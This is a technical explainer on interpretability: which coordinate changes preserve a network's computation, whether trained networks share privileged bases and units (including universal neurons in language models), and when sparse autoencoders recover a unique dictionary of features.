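Suppose two networks represent the same four features in two units each. Both store the features in opposite pairs, but they pair them differently. Network A's activation vector is (z₁ − z₂, z₃ − z₄), and network B's is (z₁ − z₃, z₂ − z₄). An active feature has the value 1 in this table:

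| Active features | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| z₂ | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| z₃ | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| z₄ | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| z₁ and z₂ | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| z₁ and z₃ | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

If at most one feature is active at a time, it can be identified from either network's vector, so both networks hold the same information. Yet no linear map turns network A's vectors into network B's. To match network B on z₁, the map must send (1, 0) to (1, 0). It must then send (−1, 0), network A's vector for z₂, to (−1, 0), but network B's vector for z₂ is (0, 1). Adding a constant vector to the map doesn't help, because the constant would have to be (0.5, 0.5) to match z₁ and z₂ but (−0.5, −0.5) to match z₃ and z₄. When exactly one feature is active and all four are equally common, the best linear map accounts for half of the variance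 in network B's vectors. It outputs (0.5, −0.5) for z₁ and (−0.5, 0.5) for z₂.

Decoding to features and re-encoding them does work. If network A's vector is (u, v), the four features are ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). Combining them in network B's way gives:

(ReLU(u) − ReLU(v), ReLU(−u) − ReLU(−v))

This is exact for each feature at any positive value. Each network encodes the features linearly, but the mapping between the networks' vectors must be nonlinear.

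If z₁ and z₂ are both active, network A's vector is (0, 0) and network B's is (1, 1). If no feature is active, both networks have (0, 0). Network A therefore has the same vector in both cases, while network B has different ones. A mapping gives only one output for each input, so no mapping from network A to network B can be right in both cases, however complicated it is.

Information can also be lost in the other direction. When z₁ and z₃ are active, the formula correctly turns network A's (1, 1) into network B's (0, 0), but nothing can recover (1, 1) from (0, 0). So when a linear map fails, the networks may arrange the same features differently, or one may have lost information that the other has.

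Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger simulation. They trained two autoencoders from different random starting points to compress and recover the same sparse features, using the true features as the training target. Linear regression from one compressed layer to the other became less accurate as the layers got narrower. This also affects the similarity scores researchers use to compare networks. Features decoded from one layer predicted the other layer almost perfectly, as long as there were enough units to recover them.

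Whether two networks pair their features differently depends partly on the data. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent four features in two dimensions. The features came in two sets of two, and those in the same set never occurred together. The networks tended to put the features of each set in opposite directions. So if z₁ and z₂ never occur together, and neither do z₃ and z₄, we expect both networks to end up with network A's pairing. If the four features are independent, equally common and equally important, the training objective doesn't favour any of the three possible pairings.

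## Which changes of coordinates leave a network's computation intact?

Copy 2 of the toy network rotated every activation vector and still scored each object correctly, because the next layer only multiplied its input by a matrix, which could undo the rotation. Most networks also contain activation functions, and later layers generally can't undo a rotation applied just before one. A symmetry is a change of a network's weights and internal coordinates that leaves its outputs unchanged. A claim about location in a layer can be definite only if it stays true whichever of the layer's symmetries we apply.

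### The condition for an allowed change

Suppose one layer computes z = Wx + b, an activation function s acts on each entry of z separately, and the next layer multiplies the result by V. The output is Vs(z). Without s, V could absorb any invertible change, as in the toy network. With s in between, changing z to Mz, for an invertible matrix M, means that the next layer receives s(Mz). It can compensate if there is an invertible matrix N such that

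s(Mz) = N s(z) for every z,

because replacing V with VN⁻¹ then gives VN⁻¹Ns(z) = Vs(z). Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of all such M the intertwiner group of s. It is a group in the mathematical sense, so combining two allowed changes, or reversing one, gives another allowed change.

For the vector z = (1, −1) and an anticlockwise rotation by 45 degrees, applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, so N can't be the rotation itself.

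No other N works either. The vectors (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) rotate to (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41), and ReLU turns both into (0, 0). Without the rotation, ReLU turns the first into (0, 1) and the second into (0, 0). The rotated layer loses a difference that the original layer keeps, and no later layer can restore it.

Copy 1's change meets the condition. It swaps the two units and multiplies them by 2 and 3, which turns (1, −1) into (−2, 3). ReLU then gives (0, 3). Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the swap and rescaling also turn into (0, 3). Copy 2 can't be the output of a ReLU layer, because its first unit is −0.71 for a white ball.

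### Why only reordering and rescaling survive

Godfrey and colleagues prove that, for almost any activation function that acts on units separately, M must have exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column. It can then only reorder and rescale the units. The proof looks at how both sides of the condition change when one entry of z changes. For row i and column j, this gives

s′(mᵢ₁z₁ + … + mᵢₙzₙ) mᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ s′(zⱼ)

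where s′ is the slope of s. Suppose row i of M had non-zero entries in two columns, j and k. If we hold zⱼ fixed and vary zₖ, the right side stays the same. The left side changes, because zₖ affects the sum inside s′ and a nonlinear function doesn't have a constant slope. So each row has only one non-zero entry, and these entries must fall in different columns for M to be invertible. The proof assumes only that s is neither constant nor linear, and that it has a slope everywhere except at finitely many points.

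Which rescalings are possible depends on the activation function:

| Activation function | Allowed changes before it |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Reordering, with positive rescaling |
| Tanh | Reordering, with sign flips |
| Sigmoid, GELU | Reordering only |
| A power such as z² or z³ | Reordering, with any non-zero rescaling |

GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU that many language models have used. Doubling its input multiplies its output by about 2.3 if the input was 1 but by about 0.29 if it was −1, so no single factor in the next layer could correct for both.

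Some activation functions act on the whole activation vector rather than on each unit separately. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, describe radial functions, which rescale the vector by an amount that depends only on its length. A rotation doesn't change that length, so rotating before the function gives the same result as rotating after it, and the next layer can undo any rotation.

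ReLU gives a layer a privileged basis, which is a set of axes that the network's own operations treat differently from other axes. Every allowed change of coordinates sends each unit's axis to some unit's axis. A direction that mixes units can be sent to infinitely many others, since rescaling the second unit turns (1, 1) into (1, 2), (1, 3) and so on. Godfrey and colleagues show that the unit axes and their negatives are the only directions that ReLU's symmetries send to a finite number of directions.

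The symmetries in the table work for any weights, but a particular network can have others. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a unit that computes ReLU(ax + b). With a = 0, it outputs zero for every x whether b is 0 or −1, yet no rescaling turns one setting into the other. Under certain conditions, tanh networks have no symmetries beyond the known ones, so two that compute the same function have the same weights apart from reordering and sign flips. ReLU networks can have extra symmetries, which became less common as layers got wider and more common as networks got deeper in experiments that Zhao and colleagues review.

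### Can retraining undo a rotation?

A later layer that can't undo a rotation exactly might still come close with some retraining. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this on a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 92% accuracy:

1. Multiply the first layer's values by a random rotation matrix before they reach the activation function.
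2. Freeze this layer and retrain all the later ones on the same photographs.
3. Rotate and freeze the second layer, retrain the rest, and continue in the same way through the network.

Retraining did not restore the accuracy. The error grew with the number of rotated layers, and it was about as high as when those layers had random weights that were never trained. Rotating and freezing just one layer also raised the error significantly, especially when the layer was deeper in the network.

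In a similar earlier test, Godfrey and colleagues applied either a random rotation or, as a control, a random reordering with positive rescaling to one layer. They then froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest for 50 passes through the data. Both changes give the later layers unfamiliar inputs, but the reordering did significantly less damage. This suggests that the rotation did harm because of the ReLU, and not simply because it disturbed a trained network.

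Brown and colleagues conclude that the directions of individual units matter and that a network can't use an arbitrary basis. This holds for a layer with fixed weights. If they had let the rotated layer, which computes OWx with a fixed rotation O, keep learning, it could have cancelled the rotation by changing W to O⁻¹W. So the experiment doesn't show that training had to arrive at these particular units. Whether separately trained networks end up with the same units, apart from their order, is a separate question.

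The experiment also gives little evidence about what the units represent. Rotation could harm a ReLU layer of polysemantic units in the same way, because it changes which differences the ReLU discards whether or not each unit stands for a single concept. The rotated layers were about as useful as random ones for this task, but they may have contained different information.

### Interpretable units with and without ReLU

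Bau and colleagues found that rotating a layer of AlexNet made far fewer of its units match labelled concepts. If ReLU is the reason, the drop should disappear in a layer without an activation function.

Godfrey and colleagues repeated the measurement on three image classifiers trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, which applies ReLU at the end of each block of layers; a version of ResNet-50 that they trained without that ReLU; and ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks an activation function at that point. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in the ordinary ResNet-50, left it about the same in the modified version, and increased it in ConvNeXt.

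The two networks without the final ReLU also had far fewer interpretable units. So removing the ReLU took away the advantage that the unit axes had over other directions, but it didn't make every direction as interpretable as a ReLU unit.

### Where a transformer has meaningful units

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one activation vector for each token, and this vector passes through the whole network as the residual stream. Attention heads copy information from one token's stream to another's, and small networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. Both read from the stream through matrices and add their results back to it.

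Each MLP has a hidden layer that applies an activation function to each unit, so the individual units are meaningful. With GELU, the only symmetry of the kind above is reordering the units. Many newer models use SwiGLU, in which each hidden unit is the product of a nonlinear gate and a linear part. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that we can multiply the linear part by a constant and divide the unit's outgoing weights by the same constant without changing the output. The constant can be negative, so the sign of the unit's activation is also a convention. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for coordinates in which language models are easier to compress, notes that the weights can't fully absorb a rotation of the hidden layer, so the model would need an extra step to apply it.

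The coordinates inside an attention head are much less definite. The dot product of a query vector and a key vector determines how much one token reads from another. If we multiply all the queries by an invertible matrix M and all the keys by the transpose of M⁻¹, every dot product stays the same. The head then takes a weighted average of value vectors and multiplies it by an output matrix, so we can undo any invertible linear change to the values by adjusting that matrix. We can also reorder the heads without changing the layer's output. So it makes sense to ask what a head does, but not what the seventh entry of its value vector represents.

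Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. *GaugeQuant* explains that a rotation of the queries and keys must then stay within each pair to preserve the computation. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters (*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, 2026), or 8,128 for a head with 128 coordinates. Rotary embeddings leave only 64, one angle per pair. They fix the pairs but not the individual coordinates within them. The allowed changes to the values' coordinates stay the same, because position embeddings don't affect the values.

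### The residual stream and normalisation

No activation function acts on the residual stream. If only matrices acted on it, we could multiply the stream by any invertible matrix without changing the network's computation, as long as we used the same one throughout the network and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream.

Normalisation reduces the set of coordinate changes that leave the computation intact. Many models apply RMSNorm to the residual stream vector before each attention or MLP layer. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by its own learned gain. Rotations preserve the root mean square, but most other invertible matrices don't.

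The gains are harder to deal with. Suppose a stream has two coordinates with gains of 1 and 2. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same operation has the matrix

(1.5, −0.5)
(−0.5, 1.5)

A rotation generally turns RMSNorm's separate scaling of each coordinate into an operation that mixes coordinates, which no list of gains can express. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) proves that if no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the network, the only rotations or reflections that keep the gains separate are those that reorder the coordinates and flip any of their signs. He checked five public models, and all met this condition. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean of the entries. Flipping one sign would change that mean, so LayerNorm allows reordering but allows sign flips only if every sign is flipped together.

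Misidentifying which coordinate changes preserve a network's computation can reduce accuracy when weights are moved between networks. Sweeney reordered the coordinates of a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and flipped signs without changing the model's function. He then moved a small set of added weights for classifying sentiment into the altered copy. Accuracy was 0.945 before the move and 0.944 after. When he accounted for the reordering but ignored the sign flips, accuracy fell to 0.523.

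However, we can also multiply the gains into the matrices that follow them, which leaves the model's function unchanged. RMSNorm then has no separate gains, and any rotation of the stream is possible. So the answer depends on whether we require the model to keep its original format:

| Part of the transformer | Allowed changes | Does a single unit make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden layer with GELU | Reordering | Yes |
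| MLP hidden layer with SwiGLU | Reordering and rescaling | Yes, apart from scale and sign |
| Queries and keys | Any invertible matrix per head | No |
| Queries and keys with rotary embeddings | Rotations within pairs, and rescaling | No, but the pairs do |
| Values | Any invertible matrix per head | No |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm with separate gains | Reordering and sign flips | Yes, apart from sign |
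| Residual stream, RMSNorm with gains absorbed | Any rotation or reflection | No |

The gains are a weak reason to look for meaning in single coordinates of the stream, since we can remove them without changing what the model does.

### Special axes that the architecture doesn't explain

Some coordinates of the residual stream nevertheless have unusually large values in trained models. Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers certain coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 of these outlier coordinates. This was surprising, because a feature with a random direction should contribute only about 1/√1280, or 3%, of its size to each coordinate.

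They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. The entries of a random direction look like draws from a normal distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. The model's activation vectors had a much higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. A high value therefore indicates special axes, although a value of 3 doesn't rule them out.

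LayerNorm was one possible cause of the outliers, so Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that had a single gain for the whole vector and therefore no preferred axes. The outliers remained and were, if anything, more extreme.

Rounding error was another possible cause of the outliers, since computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. Rotating the stream of a trained model barely changed its loss. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers that read from it and write to it performed as well as the original, and their streams had a kurtosis of about 3. When every layer used the same rotation, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for computation. When each layer had a different rotation, only small traces of the effect remained. So the transformer didn't need special axes to work well,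 but something in training produced them when the layers shared a basis.

The remaining candidate was Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the weights during training. Adam scales the update for each weight by the typical size of that weight's gradient. On its first step, a gradient of (1, 0.1) moves both weights by about the same amount, along the line through (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (0.64, 0.78). Adam again moves both coordinates about equally, but when we rotate back, the step lies along (1, 0). Plain gradient descent would follow (1, 0.1) in either case. Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam was responsible but said they hadn't conclusively shown it.

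Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) rose past 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD. They trained both models to the same loss, which took about 16 times as many steps with SGD. This is good evidence that Adam causes the outliers in a small model, but it doesn't explain how. Because SGD is so slow, the same test would take a lot of compute on larger models.

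Because of Adam's role, two transformers with the same architecture can differ in whether their residual streams have special axes. Several newer optimisers, including Muon and SOAP, could weaken the preference for the stored axes. According to Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, simplified forms of these optimisers amount to running a version of Adam in coordinates rotated according to the gradients. But Gong and colleagues note that developers often still use Adam-style updates for the embeddings, which write directly to the residual stream.

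### From special axes to features on axes

An outlier shows that training has singled out a coordinate, but not that the coordinate represents a feature. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that sparse autoencoder features align with the outlier coordinates, but leave the question for future work.

Features and activations also don't always line up with the axes when the architecture makes those axes special. In Bird's small autoencoders, which he trained without normalisation or Adam, the activation vectors clustered strongly around some of the privileged axes and hardly at all around others. The five-unit ReLU layer in *Toy Models of Superposition* had a privileged basis regardless of the data, but whether features got their own units depended on how rare the features were.

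Even without superposition, features can lie off the special axes. For example, the version of the toy network whose units carry red + round and round still gives every object its original score. A ReLU layer can produce these values, since they are never negative. The change from (red, round) to (red + round, round) is not in ReLU's intertwiner group, because it fails for vectors such as (1, −1). But it works for every object the network receives, since ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged. Zhao and colleagues use the term data-dependent symmetry for changes that preserve the output only on particular data. Both networks have the same privileged basis, but only the original has a unit for red.

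## Do separately trained networks put the same features in the same units?

An activation function such as ReLU makes the unit axes special, but it doesn't determine which features end up on them. That also depends on training, and two training runs usually start from different random weights. Because reordering a layer's units doesn't change what the network computes, unit 12 in one network has no particular connection to unit 12 in another. We have to work out which units correspond before we can compare them.

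### How unit matching works

Matching takes three steps:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record every unit's value for each input.
2. Calculate the correlation between each unit xᵢ of the first network and each unit yⱼ of the second. Two layers of 4,096 units give about 17 million correlations.
3. Find the ordering p of the second network's units that gives the highest average correlation, (1/n) Σᵢ corr(xᵢ, y₍ₚ₍ᵢ₎₎).

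Step 3 is a standard assignment problem, so efficient algorithms can solve it without trying all n! orderings of a layer's n units. Multiplying a unit's activations by a positive number doesn't change its correlations, so the procedure ignores reordering and positive rescaling, which are exactly the changes a ReLU layer allows.

Suppose red bricks, red balls, white bricks and white balls are equally common. Matching the original toy network to copy 1 then gives two pairs with a correlation of 1. Every correlation with copy 2 is 0.71 or −0.71, and the best pairing averages 0.71. This average is high only because the layer has two units, since no unit in copy 2 stands for red. In a layer of 4,096 uncorrelated units, a unit's best match after a random rotation would typically have a correlation of about 0.06. Correlations between units in real layers raise this figure, so a matching score means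 little without a baseline.

One-to-one matching can also be too strict. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) describe two networks, one that represents faces with six units and another that uses five. One-to-one matching pairs five of the six units with face units in the other network, but pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated unit. Many-to-one matching, or semi-matching, avoids this by pairing each unit with its most correlated counterpart, even if that counterpart is already paired with another unit.

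Semi-matching has the opposite fault, because it tends to rate a wide layer as similar to everything. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) describes two networks, X and Y, with three units each, and a third network, Z, whose six units match all of them. X and Y both get a perfect semi-matching score against Z, even though no unit in X is correlated with any unit in Y. The paper proposes soft matching instead, in which each unit in X has a weight of 1/3, and this weight is divided among Z's units so that each receives exactly 1/6. Only half of a unit's weight can therefore go to its exact match, and the other half goes to units it isn't correlated with, so X scores 0.5 against Z. When two layers are the same size, soft matching gives the same result as one-to-one matching.

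### Matches in image classifiers

Li and colleagues trained four networks based on AlexNet from different random weights. All four classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the ImageNet validation photographs correctly. Some units had nearly perfect counterparts in another network, but many had none, especially in the later convolutional layers:

| Convolutional layer | Number of units | Units with no match above 0.5 |
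|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, since one unit then accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. Li and colleagues got similar results using mutual information instead of correlation, which would miss some nonlinear relationships.

A unit without a single counterpart might still correspond to a small group, as the original toy network's unit for red corresponds to both units of copy 2. Li and colleagues looked for such groups by predicting each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. On average, they needed 4.7 units to predict one in the first layer and 2.5 to predict one in the second, with a modest loss of accuracy. They concluded that these layers mix a local code with a slightly distributed one. In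 the other three layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the networks differed or the fitting had failed.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, searched for matching groups more systematically. They said that a set of units X in one network matches a set Y in the other if weighted sums of Y's units can reproduce each unit in X to within a relative error ε, and vice versa. To find the largest match, they started with both complete layers and repeatedly removed units that the other network's remaining units couldn't reproduce, until no more could be removed. They then looked for simple matches, which can't be built from smaller ones. The original toy network and copy 1 have two simple matches, each pairing one unit with one unit. The original and copy 2 have only one, which includes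 all the units in both networks.

Wang and colleagues tested VGG and ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In most convolutional layers, only a small share of the units belonged to any match, and in deep networks almost none did. Layers near the input and output sometimes matched better overall, but even there almost no single units or small groups matched. The researchers attribute the similarity near the output to both networks giving mostly correct answers, which forces their last layers to resemble each other.

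Wang and colleagues' test is much stricter than requiring a correlation of 0.5. Even an ε of 0.5 requires two single units to have a cosine similarity (a correlation without subtracting the means) of at least 0.87. The test also allows only linear combinations, so it can miss features that two networks share in superposition. Networks A and B, which stored the same four features in different opposite pairs, have no match at any ε below 0.7 when one feature is active at a time. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) raises the same concern about scores from unit matching. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks had learned different representations or their measure was the wrong one.

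### Random networks and rotated networks as baselines

Brown and colleagues, who found that retraining couldn't undo a rotation, also asked whether separate training runs arrive at the same units. They took pairs of ResNet-20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and matched their units one-to-one to get the highest average correlation, which they call permutation correlation. If wider networks converged on the same units, this correlation should rise towards 1 with width, but it stayed nearly constant, even at 32 times the standard width. At all but the narrowest widths, it was also higher between two untrained, random networks than between two trained ones. The researchers took these results as evidence against networks converging on the same units.

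Khosla and Williams reached a more positive conclusion with a different baseline. They took two trained ResNet-20 networks and gradually rotated the activation space of one, from no rotation to a completely random one. The soft-matching score between the networks fell steadily, in both early and late layers. It should have stayed about the same if the unit axes had nothing in common. The score also fell when they compared ResNet-20 with VGG16, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100.

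These findings are compatible. A random network differs from a trained one in everything it represents, and its units may correlate well with those of another random network because both respond to broad properties of an image, such as brightness. A rotation changes only the axes, so any fall in the score must come from that change. The rotated baseline is therefore the better test of whether training favours particular units. But a score above that baseline shows only that the units agree more than they would by chance, which can be true even when the permutation correlation is well below 1.

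An average also doesn't show which units agree. Suppose the average best-match correlation is 0.3 after a random rotation and 0.36 without one. A tenth of the units could have close counterparts, with correlations of 0.9, while the rest match at the chance level of 0.3, or every unit could match slightly better than chance, at 0.36. Only in the first case could we point to particular units that the networks share.

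Theory gives some reason to expect agreement. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if two networks are sufficiently minimal and their task is sufficiently hard, linear similarity in adjacent layers forces their individual units to correspond. The limit on a ReLU layer's symmetries suggests why. If linear maps connect two networks both before and after a ReLU, those maps can normally only reorder and rescale the units. Exceptions can occur when the inputs cover only part of the space, as with the toy network in which one unit carries red + round and another carries round. Large trained networks often contain near-duplicate units, so they may not be minimal enough for the theorem to apply.

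### Universal neurons in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared individual neurons across five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Over 100 million tokens of text, they correlated each neuron in the MLP hidden layers of one model with every MLP hidden-layer neuron in the other four. They then repeated this after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of them, which approximates a rotation. A neuron's excess correlation is its highest correlation before the mixing minus its highest correlation after it, averaged over the four models.

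Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.16%. They acknowledge that there is no principled threshold, and the choice greatly affects the share. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), a later study of GPT-2 small, found that 11.3% of neurons counted as universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6.

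Most universal neurons were easy to interpret. The most common kind responded to a particular word or part of a word. Others responded to a comma just before the current token, to a token's position in the text, to plurals or negation, or to topics such as medicine. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. Universal neurons were usually inactive but occasionally had very high values, as expected of units that each detect one specific feature. Many had near-duplicates in the same model, so even a clearly shared feature wasn't always located in a single unit.

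Nandan and colleagues followed five GPT-2 small models through training, using 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons was 4.74% after 100,000 steps, 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000, so most of the agreement appeared in the first quarter of training. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

They also deleted neurons by setting their outputs to zero. Deleting all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, and the first layer's universal neurons mattered most. Deleting all the others, roughly 94% of the total, reportedly changed the predictions very little. If this result held up, most of the MLP neurons in these models would be nearly dispensable, which would be surprising. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so part of the difference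 may come from the size of the weights rather than from the neurons being shared. Comparing universal neurons with others that have similarly large weights would help separate the two explanations.

### Larger and newer models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) extended the search for matching neurons to models with up to 30 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families. They compared models of similar size from different families, and counted two MLP neurons as a match if each was the other's most highly correlated neuron. They call matching neurons Rosetta Neurons.

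The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. Two models with ten times as many neurons therefore have three to five times as many matches, but the fraction of neurons that match falls to between a third and a half of its previous value. Vision models with up to 5 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Untrained networks had very few matches. Brown and colleagues got a different result for random networks, but they averaged over every unit in a layer, whereas Dravid and colleagues counted only mutual best matches.

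Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern through superposition. A feature important enough to get a neuron mostly to itself is likely to get one in any network trained on similar data, while each network combines the features that share neurons in its own way. Larger models have more of both kinds of neuron, but the number of shared neurons grows faster. Consistent with this account, the matched neurons became more selective as models grew, while the rest remained less selective. The percentages Dravid and colleagues report aren't comparable with Gurnee and colleagues' figures, because a mutual best match doesn't have to exceed a fixed correlation.

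Both studies examined MLP neurons. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested the coordinates of the hidden states that pass between layers in 12 language models from six families. They recorded the models' responses to 627 sentences, used some of the sentences to match Pythia-160M's coordinates to those of the other models, and measured the correlations on the rest. They ignored the sign of a correlation when choosing matches, which suits coordinates whose sign is arbitrary.

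The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models, including pairs with different architectures. The original axes still fell well short of the best alignment possible with a rotation, so de Varda and colleagues call them "partially canonical". Because randomly rotated axes score almost as high, a raw correlation of 0.27 would be weak evidence on its own that the models share axes.

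### Averaging two networks after matching

Another way to test for agreement is to match two networks' units and then average their weights. Suppose we swap the toy network's two units and average the result with the original. Each unit then computes half of red plus half of round, and the next layer's weights are both 2.5. A red brick and a white ball both score 2.5, so the averaged network can't distinguish them. If we undo the swap before averaging, we get the original network back.

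Git Re-Basin, a method published in 2023, applies this idea to trained networks. It reorders one network's units to match the other's, then blends the weights as (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂ for t between 0 and 1. The barrier is how much the error rises as the weights are blended. According to Brown and colleagues, wide networks trained on CIFAR-10 have a barrier below 2 percentage points after reordering, while the barrier for ImageNet networks remains large. A low barrier could suggest that the two networks have nearly the same units in a different order.

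Brown and colleagues found that this reading overstates the agreement. As their networks got wider, the barrier fell but the permutation correlation hardly changed. The barrier also fell with width when they averaged networks without reordering the units. Averaging a trained network with a random one also did less damage in wider networks, even though the random network had learned nothing. They conclude that wide networks are more robust to noise. Each unit in the next layer sums contributions from many units, and unrelated contributions from the second network partly cancel, so the first network's signal survives. Low error after averaging is therefore weak evidence that two networks put the same features in the same units.

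### Sharing the early layers

Sharing early layers can make separately trained networks agree more closely. Brown and colleagues copied a trained network's first few layers into a second network, froze them, and trained the second network's remaining layers from new random weights. Freezing just two blocks of layers significantly raised the permutation correlation in both ConvNeXt models trained on CIFAR-10 and vision transformers trained on ImageNet.

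They also fed the output of one network's earlier layers directly into the other's later layers, without reordering any units. The combined network made fewer errors when the two networks shared frozen layers. Combining networks this way requires units at the same position to respond to the same features in both, because the later layers take each feature from a particular position.

The results were similar in a standard ResNet-20 and in a version with no activation function acting on its residual stream, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a fully linear stream carrying the shared layers' axes through the rest of the network. Whatever the mechanism, a unit's number can be meaningful across networks with a common origin. These are usually fine-tuned versions of one model, which inherit all their units from the same base.

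## Do sparse autoencoders find one definite set of features?

Matching single units can't reveal a feature that a network spreads over several units. To find such features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that rewrites a layer's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. The list depends on the SAE's random starting weights, its size and how it limits the number of active directions. If training always led to the same list, its directions would be good candidates for the locations of features.

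### How an SAE works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector y into a list of latent activations f, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation of y:

f = s(Ey + c), ŷ = Df + b

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and s is an activation function. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, and together the columns form the dictionary, which usually has many more latents than the layer has units. Training minimises the average of

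‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets its strength. Developers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the latents smaller. The original design uses ReLU for s. TopK SAEs keep the k largest latents for each input and set the rest to zero, so they don't need the penalty.

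Without a limit on the number of active latents, the dictionary would be arbitrary, because the decoder could undo any invertible change to f. Sparsity can rule out most of the alternative dictionaries. In copy 2 of the toy network, no unit stands for red. If objects are red or round to varying degrees but never both, the activation vectors lie on two lines, one through (0.71, 0.71) for red and one through (−0.71, 0.71) for round. A dictionary of two latents can describe every object with a single active latent only if its directions lie along those lines. An SAE could therefore find red in copy 2 without being given the rotation.

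### When sparse data determine the dictionary

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that this works much more generally. Suppose that y = Az, where the columns of A are the directions of n features and z lists their activations, at most k of which are nonzero. Compressed sensing recovers z when A is known, but here A is unknown too. The paper assumes the spark condition, that no two different lists z with at most k active features give the same y. Given enough samples, any dictionary of n directions that reproduces the data exactly, with at most k active at a time, must then have the same columns as A, up to order and scale.

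The proof is short for k = 1. Each feature alone produces vectors along one line, so the other dictionary must contain a direction along that line. The spark condition ensures that no two features share a line, so the n features account for all n directions in the other dictionary. For k = 2, each pair of features spans a plane. The plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3 only along the direction of feature 1, so the planes together determine the individual directions.

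The number of samples in the theorem depends on how many sets of k features can be active together. With random feature values, k + 1 samples from each set are enough. For 10 features with two active at a time, there are 45 sets, so 135 samples are enough. For 16,384 features with 64 active, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ sets, far more than any training run could cover. Fewer samples might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

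Real activations may also violate the theorem's other assumptions. Nobody knows n or k for a trained network, the number of active features may vary, and SAEs don't reconstruct activation vectors exactly. Some features may have directions that violate the spark condition. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that SAE dictionaries can contain latents with nearly identical or opposite directions, a known obstacle to uniqueness. Even if the best dictionary is unique, training may not reach it.

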